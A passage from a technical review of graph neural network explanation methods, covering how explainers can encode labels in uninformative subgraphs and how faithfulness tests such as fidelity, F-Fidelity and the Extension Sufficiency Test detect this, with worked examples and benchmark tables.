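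The explanations with matching clearly change with what the model learned. But 0.266 may be too low. A model that used only the base would get about a third of the unbiased graphs right, so this model still relied heavily on the motif. Yet the explainer ranked most motif edges below the background.

### Requiring the prediction to change without the subgraph

A subgraph is sufficient if f makes the same prediction from it alone, and necessary if f changes its prediction when it is missing. CF², a method by Tan and colleagues (2022), looks for small subgraphs that meet both conditions. Azzolin and colleagues list two scores from the same work, PS and PN. PS deletes everything outside the explanation, and PN deletes the explanation itself. A simplified loss with both requirements is

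−log p_f(ŷ|G') − μ log(1 − p_f(ŷ|G∖G')) + λ|G'|,

where G∖G' is the graph without the explanation's edges and |G'| is the number of edges in the explanation.

For a house graph with μ = 1, suppose again that f gives the correct class a probability of 0.966 if the motif is present and 0.5 if it is absent. Before the size penalty, the house scores 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 bits. Edge a scores 1 + 4.88 = 5.88 bits, because removing the edge leaves the house intact. The empty subgraph has the same score but no edges to penalize, so edge a can never be optimal.

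Necessity alone would not be enough, since deleting a single edge of the house may break the motif. That edge scores 1 + 1 = 2 bits here, and with a size weight above 0.19 it scores better than the complete house. Later methods combine both conditions in the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a fixed f, this can be measured as the fraction of graphs where the prediction stays the same on G' and changes on G∖G', which is zero for the trivial explainer.

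Suppose a graph contains two houses, and either is sufficient for the prediction. Neither is necessary, because f can still detect one if the other is removed. An explanation therefore meets both conditions only if removing it breaks both houses, even if a user would be satisfied with seeing one. It need not contain both in full, however. If f recognises only complete houses, the smallest subgraph that meets both conditions is one whole house plus a single edge of the other, seven edges in all. The seventh edge looks arbitrary to a user who doesn't know about the second house. Molecules with both an NO₂ and an NH₂ group raise the same problem if either group alone makes f predict that they are mutagenic.

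Default classes cause a different failure. If f recognises only houses and predicts "cycle" otherwise, deleting edges from a cycle graph will not create a house, so no subgraph is necessary for the prediction. The cycle, edge b and the empty subgraph all fail the necessity test equally, and the choice between them depends on the objective's other terms. Edge b is sufficient for this model, so requiring necessity does not prevent it from being chosen.

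Selective evidence can also be both sufficient and necessary. In the earlier example of a node with five red neighbours and four blue ones, two red edges are enough for f to predict "red", and deleting them leaves three red neighbours and four blue ones, which reverses the prediction. An explanation consisting of those two edges omits every blue neighbour.

The removal test also gives f an unfamiliar graph. Tai and colleagues warn that in self-explainable networks this problem is worse for the graph left after removal than for the explanation, because the encoder is trained on explanations but never on what lies outside them. The prediction may therefore change because the remaining graph is unfamiliar.

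Azzolin and colleagues point out a more basic problem with self-explainable networks. An edge can be necessary for the output merely because the extractor uses it to signal the class to the classifier. Suppose a jointly trained classifier predicts "house" from edge a, "cycle" from edge b, and gives the two classes equal probability otherwise. If edge a is deleted from a house graph and the extractor then returns nothing, the classifier no longer favors "house". Adding necessity to the training loss of such a network could even reinforce this signalling.

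### Encouraging connected subgraphs

PGExplainer has an optional penalty on scattered explanations. For two edges that meet at node i, with weights w_ij and w_ik, it is

−(1 − w_ij) log(1 − w_ik) − w_ij log w_ik.

If two edges that share a node both have weight 0.9, the penalty is 0.47 bits. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 3.0 bits. Neighbouring edges therefore tend to be kept or removed together. The resulting explanation can still be disconnected, because the other terms in the loss can outweigh the penalty and the penalty compares only edges that share a node.

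Edge a can easily avoid the penalty. If it has no adjacent edges, it incurs none, and if it has some, the explainer can return them too. Strictly requiring connected explanations would not help either. Zhao and Zhang describe SubgraphX as a search over connected subgraphs, but a single edge is a connected subgraph. The requirement rules out only those codes made of scattered edges, and it can also rule out good explanations, for example when a prediction depends on two chemical groups at opposite ends of a molecule.

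### Redundant edges and the size penalty

Self-explainable networks often include unnecessary edges in their explanations. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examine why networks that differ only in their random seed give different explanations. They trace this to weak penalties on size or information, which let unnecessary edges keep high scores, with different edges doing so in each run.

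SMGNN's loss shows why the strength of the penalty matters:

CE(Y, Ŷ) + β|G'|/|G|,

where |G'| is the sum of the edge scores and |G| is the number of edges in the graph. Consider a house graph with 20 edges and a classifier that reads both the house and edge a without error. The whole graph then has a loss of β, the house 0.3β and edge a 0.05β. With β = 0.01, removing all 14 background edges lowers the loss by only 0.007, which small differences in training could easily outweigh. With β = 1, replacing the house with edge a saves 0.25. The signal has the lowest loss at any positive β, but stronger pressure makes finding it much more rewarding.

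β is usually chosen by validation accuracy, which can make redundancy worse. According to Tai and colleagues, this can leave the penalty too weak, as can variation between graphs, because no single β suits them all. A network that keeps nearly the whole graph may classify very well. On the larger mutagenicity dataset, GAT, which has no size penalty, had 93.0% accuracy with an average edge score of 0.89.

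An experiment by Azzolin and colleagues suggests that a code can greatly improve a network's accuracy when the network has trouble selecting useful evidence. On the digit graphs of MNISTsp, DIR's accuracy averaged 42% with ordinary training and 95% when they trained it to encode the label in background patches. SMGNN's rose from 90% to 95%. They also recommend turning off other penalties when training a network to use such a code, so the code may not account for the whole gain. Without a convenient code, strong pressure can lower accuracy, as it did for SMGNN on BA-2motifs.

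To reduce redundancy, Tai and colleagues propose combining explanations from several independently trained networks, which lowers the score of an unnecessary edge that only some of them select. This could also weaken an arbitrary label code. If half the networks use edge a for houses and half use edge b, averaging gives both edges the same score in every graph, so the choice of edge no longer reveals the class. But averaging would hide the signalling without making any of the networks use visible evidence.

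### Feeding the explanation back

A network is self-consistent if it returns the same explanation when it receives that explanation as its input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, turn this into a training objective. They first train a network as usual, then freeze its encoder and adjust the explainer and classifier with the extra loss

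L_SC = |G'⁽¹⁾ − G'⁽²⁾|,

the difference between the edge scores from the first and second passes.

Faithfulness, which Tai and colleagues define as f(G') = f(G), does not in general imply self-consistency, although they argue that it does. A network could return a house as its explanation for the whole graph, return only the roof when it receives the house, and predict "house" both times. The reverse implication holds if the classifier receives only the explanation and the scores are all-or-nothing, because identical explanations then lead to identical predictions.

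Edge a also meets this requirement. When the network receives edge a alone, the only non-empty explanation it can return is edge a, which the classifier again labels "house". An extractor that wasn't trained for consistency might fail, because it chose edge a after detecting a house and the second input contains no house. But L_SC trains it to score edge a highly even when the edge appears alone. The loss could therefore remove an inconsistency that might have exposed the code.

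Returning the whole graph is another perfectly self-consistent solution, and training sometimes finds it. The later analysis by Tai and colleagues compares networks before and after consistency training on the larger mutagenicity dataset:

| Network | AUC | Average edge score | Prediction changed on the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.37% |
| GAT, consistency training | 0.818 | 1.000 | 0.00% |
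| GAT, consistency training and size penalty | 0.983 | 0.096 | 0.61% |
| SMGNN | 0.981 | 0.205 | 1.72% |
| SMGNN, consistency training | 0.983 | 0.096 | 0.61% |

Without a size penalty, GAT kept almost every edge, which made its predictions perfectly stable and its explanations worse. The third and fifth rows are identical, presumably because adding a size penalty to GAT turns it into SMGNN. On the Benzene molecules, where SMGNN had more room to improve, consistency training raised its AUC from 0.844 to 0.901.

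In that analysis, Tai and colleagues also ask why scores change on the second pass even though the network's weights do not. The first explanation weakens some edges, so nodes receive different messages, which can change the scores computed from those nodes. Tai and colleagues suggest that some edges keep high scores and others keep low scores because the network detects lasting features of their end nodes, while the scores of the remaining edges depend mainly on their surroundings. This would explain why motif edges usually stay stable while some background edges do not, but they acknowledge that they infer the three groups from behaviour and cannot identify them directly in the network.

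They also derive a condition for the scores to fit within a total budget K with probability at least q:

K ≥ |E_p|μ_p + |E_n|μ_n + |E_c|(μ_c + ½√(q/(1−q))).

The three terms cover edges with stable high scores, edges with stable low scores and edges that depend on context, and each μ is a group's average score. The condition is very loose because, at q = 0.8, the square-root term alone adds 1 for each context-dependent edge, which is the highest score an edge can have. The condition supports the general idea that a smaller budget leaves less room for background edges, but it can't be used to predict when a network will switch from a motif to a signal.

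Their practical method, Self-Denoising, needs no retraining. If an edge's score m changes by Δ on the second pass, its new score is

max(0, (1 − ηΔ)m),

where η sets the strength of the correction. This raised AUC for all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets in the main experiment, by up to 3.9 percentage points, while adding 4–6% to the running time. Combining five networks adds about 400%. A label signal that stays stable on the second pass keeps its full score, so the correction removes noise around the signal and leaves the signal itself.

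Cai and colleagues feed explanations back repeatedly, multiplying the old and new scores each time so that no edge can regain weight. Their fine-tuning loss adds the average difference between the masks from all passes. They prove that some optimal sequence uses the same mask throughout, assuming the extractor can produce any sequence of non-increasing scores. The proof repeats a mask that is optimal for a single pass. If that mask is a label signal, repeating it is also optimal, so the new objective excludes none of the old trivial solutions.

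Better edge rankings also do not always improve predictions. Fine-tuning improved the rankings on Spurious-Motif, but on the version with the strongest false correlation, classification accuracy with one standard backbone went from 44.2% to 42.5%, a change well within the variation between runs. On MolBACE, a dataset of drug-like molecules, the same procedure lowered the classification score from 73.8 to 61.8, apparently because repeated masking discarded evidence the classifier needed.

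## Detecting explanations that carry no evidence

When a training loss permits label signals, the remaining safeguard is to test the explanations afterwards. Measuring accuracy doesn't help, because a label signal can produce perfectly accurate predictions. Researchers instead compare the explanation with a known answer, or change the graph and run the model again. The result of the second test depends heavily on whether the model is fixed or was trained to read the signal.

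### Comparing with a known motif

On benchmarks with a known motif, researchers usually rank edges by their explanation scores and compute the AUC. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also lists the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted edges that belong to the motif with the share of the motif they cover. Suppose a house graph has 20 edges, and an explainer gives edge a, which lies outside the motif, a score of 1 and every other edge 0. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.46, slightly worse than chance, so this test easily detects the signal.

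Most real datasets have no known motif to check explanations against, and an explanation can match the expected answer while hiding what else the network uses. Azzolin and colleagues showed this by colouring two corner patches of each MNISTsp graph according to its digit. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to classify the graphs while highlighting only the digit and its surroundings. Both networks reached an F1 of 99% and almost perfect accuracy. Swapping in another digit's colours cut accuracy to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN, and blacking out the digit cut it to about 9%. The networks therefore needed both the digit and the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit.

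### Deleting the explanation or everything else

Fidelity tests need no known motif. If p_f(y|G) is the probability that f gives to the label, the two standard measures are averages over graphs of

Fidelity+ = p_f(y|G) − p_f(y|G∖G') and Fidelity− = p_f(y|G) − p_f(y|G').

A high Fidelity+ (F⁺) means the explanation is necessary, and a low Fidelity− (F⁻) means it is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two measures into a single score, 2F⁺(1 − F⁻)/(F⁺ + 1 − F⁻).

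The fixed model f gives the correct class a probability of 0.966 when the motif is present and 0.5 otherwise. The house has a Fidelity+ of 0.466 and a Fidelity− of 0, for a combined score of 0.64. Edge a has a Fidelity+ of 0 and a Fidelity− of 0.466, for a combined score of 0. Fidelity can therefore be used to detect this signal when f is fixed. It can't be used to detect the opposite failure, in which the explanation is the whole graph, because the whole graph scores as well as the house.

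### Keeping the test graphs realistic

Both deletions can leave graphs unlike any that f was trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) limits this by deleting only a few edges at a time. Its version of Fidelity+ deletes each explanation edge with probability 0.1, and its Fidelity− keeps the explanation and deletes each of the remaining edges with the same probability. It averages each measure over 50 random deletions.

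Zheng and colleagues evaluated the measures by damaging true motifs, removing some edges at random and adding others. A good Fidelity+ should fall as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation of −1 between score and damage. For one network on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 for ordinary Fidelity+ and −1.00 for the robust version. The robust version did about as well in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, it ranked the explanations exactly backwards, which they attribute to that network's poor generalisation.

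*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also adapts the model. An earlier method, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs without the features that the explainer selected, so that the model has seen such inputs before it is tested on them. But the retrained model can infer the class from which features are missing, and this brings the signal problem into the evaluation. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, much as EVAL-X trains its predictor. During the test, it removes at most the same share of the input as during fine-tuning, which is 10% by default.

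Fine-tuning helped considerably on images. With 10% of the pixels missing, a network's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 dataset fell from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from the GradCAM method and checked whether the scores after removing important pixels ranked the explanations correctly. The ideal correlation was again −1. F-Fidelity reached −0.60, compared with 0.20 for robust fidelity, 0.81 for ordinary fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR.

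F-Fidelity's main experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. Graphs can be harder because deleting nodes at random may change the correct label. Azzolin and colleagues raise this objection to training an EVAL-X predictor on tasks that involve counting nodes. F-Fidelity's defaults also work poorly for very small explanations. Its test for necessity removes half of the explanation's elements, rounded down. A single-edge explanation therefore loses nothing and scores zero, even if the edge is a real reason for the prediction.

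### Swapping the rest of the graph

Another option is to keep the explanation and replace everything else with the corresponding part of another graph, as MixupExplainer does during training. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) uses this swap to measure sufficiency. In its strict definition, an explanation is sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the output, and necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output. The paper proves that perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative for networks that give every distinct input a distinct output. Practical tests therefore try a limited set of changes and tolerate small differences in the output.

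The choice of replacements can reverse a comparison between networks. On a synthetic benchmark, one of three networks ranked last when the replacements resembled the training data and first when they came from a shifted dataset. A company that certifies its own explanations could therefore choose the test on which they score best.

Standard necessity tests also fail to detect irrelevant edges that pad an explanation. If three edges matter, deleting an explanation that contains them removes all three, whether or not it also contains 20 irrelevant edges. Robust Fidelity+, which deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, has the same weakness. When the researchers enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21 on a 100-point scale. Their alternative deletes a fixed number of edges, so padding makes it less likely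 to delete the important ones. Its score fell from 54 to 34 after the same change.

### Testing the green and violet nodes

Many of these tests fail on the code from the red-and-blue graphs, where the green node stands for "negative" and the violet node for "positive". If the red and blue counts are tied, the extractor returns green. If the classifier receives neither the green nor the violet node, it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The example here uses a negative graph with 60 red and 30 blue nodes, and a positive graph with 30 red and 60 blue nodes. Each test reruns the extractor and classifier on the changed graph.

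1. Keep only the explanation. The green node alone comes with no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so the extractor returns it again and the prediction stays negative. The violet node alone is also a tie, but the extractor now needs a green node that is missing, so the prediction changes. Green passes and violet fails.
2. Delete the explanation. The extractor still counts the colours correctly but can't find the node it needs, and the classifier falls back to 0.5. Both nodes pass as necessary.
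3. Delete random edges outside the explanation. This leaves the colour counts unchanged, so both pass. The corresponding necessity test can't run, because neither node has any edges.
4. Swap the complement. In their 2026 tests, Azzolin and colleagues take the replacement from a graph of the same class, so the majority colour stays the same and both pass. A replacement from the opposite class would have exposed both.
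5. Delete up to 10% of the nodes outside the explanation, as F-Fidelity would. This removes at most 9 nodes and can't reverse a majority of 60 to 30. If the fine-tuned copy keeps the original rule, both pass.

The green node therefore passes the standard deletion tests for both sufficiency and necessity, even though it appears in every graph and does not affect the count.

The second step is misleading because the classifier learned to rely on these nodes, so deleting one shows only that the classifier depends on the signal. Azzolin and colleagues make the same argument for any binary task, any extractor rule, and any two subgraphs used as signals. They conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for detecting this kind of failure.

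### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Their alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph that contains the explanation and lies inside the original. If F is the whole network and d measures the difference between two predictions, then

EST(G',G) = max d(F(G), F(H)), over all H with G' ⊆ H ⊆ G.

There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the test samples 50. Each sample keeps the whole explanation, keeps each other node with probability ½, and then keeps each remaining edge outside the explanation with probability ½. The test takes the largest change across the samples, so a large change in one sample is enough.

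Deleting nodes at random can reverse the colour majority, which makes the extractor look for the other signal. With 50 blue nodes and 40 red ones, each sample has about a 17% chance of reversing the majority, so 50 samples are almost certain to expose the code. With 60 blue nodes and 30 red ones, the chance of a reversal is only about 0.1% per sample, so 50 samples expose the code about 5% of the time and 1,000 samples about two-thirds of the time.

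Azzolin and colleagues prove that if EST could check every possible graph, it would accept all prime implicants, because adding back more of the graph to one never changes the prediction. They also prove that it would reject any subgraph that changes the prediction when taken alone, such as the violet node. It would reject the green node too, because adding back enough blue nodes changes the prediction.

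### A benchmark of known failures

Azzolin and colleagues checked faithfulness tests on networks they had deliberately trained to highlight irrelevant nodes, so they knew a good test should reject the explanations. Earlier researchers had mostly validated these tests against known motifs or randomly damaged explanations, but random damage does not make an explanation encode the label.

The rejection ratio is the share of graphs for which at least one change alters the prediction, in a sufficiency test, or leaves it unchanged, in a necessity test. Each test that samples changes was limited to 50 changes per graph. The table gives the range of average rejection ratios across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, in per cent.

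| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity− | Complement swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentiment | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

On the red-and-blue graphs, edge deletion and complement swapping missed nearly all the explanations that carry no evidence, as expected from the worked example. EST still missed about half. For GSAT, raising the budget to 1,000 increased the share EST detected to about 65%. The other tests either stayed at roughly 17% or below or did not improve with a larger budget.

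A test could also achieve a high ratio by rejecting everything. To check for this, the researchers trained networks to highlight all the information needed for the prediction, which was every node of the majority colour in the red-and-blue graphs and the digit and its surroundings in MNISTsp. EST rejected only 1% of these explanations on the coloured graphs and 1–7% on MNISTsp. Complement swapping rejected 76–93% and 35–86% respectively, which makes its 99% on MNISTsp much less impressive. One likely reason for its errors on the coloured graphs is that another positive graph can contain more red nodes than the original has blue ones, so the swap changes the correct label.

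On the networks that hid their use of the corner colours, EST rejected 51–54% of explanations. Fidelity− did nearly as well, at 45–51%, but robust Fidelity− rejected none for SMGNN and 16% for GSAT.

### Results on normally trained networks

The same researchers also applied EST to the networks they had trained without planting any explanations. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that each test rejected.

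| Dataset | Network | EST | Fidelity− | Robust fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
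| Sentiment | DIR | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The MNISTsp results match what the networks highlighted. SMGNN returned background patches, while GSAT returned the digit with some background. In some cases the older tests failed completely, which the averages don't show. In one SMGNN run on the red-and-blue graphs, the explanations of negative graphs were the green and violet nodes. Fidelity− accepted all of these explanations, while EST rejected 99% of them.

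GSAT got a perfect EST result on the sentiment data because it returned the whole text, which left nothing to delete. EST cannot detect redundancy, so adding irrelevant nodes to an explanation can only help it pass.

EST can also reject faithful explanations, because it removes about half the nodes outside the explanation and the network may respond differently to the resulting graphs only because they are unfamiliar. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. The problem could be serious for molecules, where half the atoms may not form a plausible compound. The check with sufficient explanations covered only the red-and-blue graphs and MNISTsp, so it's unclear how many of the rejections for molecules are false alarms. A rejection also doesn't prove that there is a label code, since an explanation containing only half of a genuine motif would be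 rejected too.

Some encodings pass EST because it only deletes parts of the graph. If an explanation contains all 60 blue nodes of a positive graph, deleting nodes outside it cannot produce a red majority. But the 60 blue nodes do not show that the graph has fewer than 60 red ones, so the choice of colour still carries information about the label. Default classes cause the same problem. If f recognises only houses, edge b passes every time. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether prime implicants can be uninformative. Edge b is an uninformative prime implicant if explanations must contain at least one edge.

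### Training a new network on the explanations

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose judging explanations by whether they help a new network classify unfamiliar graphs. They reason that the parts of a graph that cause its label should still predict it when the rest of the data changes.

Each dataset is divided into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, and a new network is trained on one part and tested on the others. The network receives whole graphs, but an extra loss penalises it if its output is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage change in accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs compared with a network trained without this loss. If the loss raises accuracy from 70% to 73.5%, for example, the score is 5%.

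The study trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four architectures and eight explainers. In the main comparison, the known correct explanations gave positive scores with a graph attention network in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and part, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each reported score is the highest of those on the three remaining parts, which biases the results upwards, so the smallest scores mean little. With another architecture, the correct explanations gave negative scores in two cases.

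On the mutagenic molecules, most explainers improved accuracy, but by much less than the correct explanations did. Input×Gradient lowered it in two of the four cases. On synthetic graphs with triangle motifs, many explainers scored exactly zero because Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and mark every occurrence of that pattern in the positive graphs. The pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the loss had no nodes left to penalise.

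It should be hard to score well on EGS with a label code. The new network receives no explanations during testing, so it cannot use the code, and a network trained to ignore the house in favour of edge a should do worse. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a code. EGS also measures whether an explanation identifies the causes of the label, rather than whether it is faithful to the original model. If that model relied on a misleading background, an explanation that correctly showed this would score poorly.
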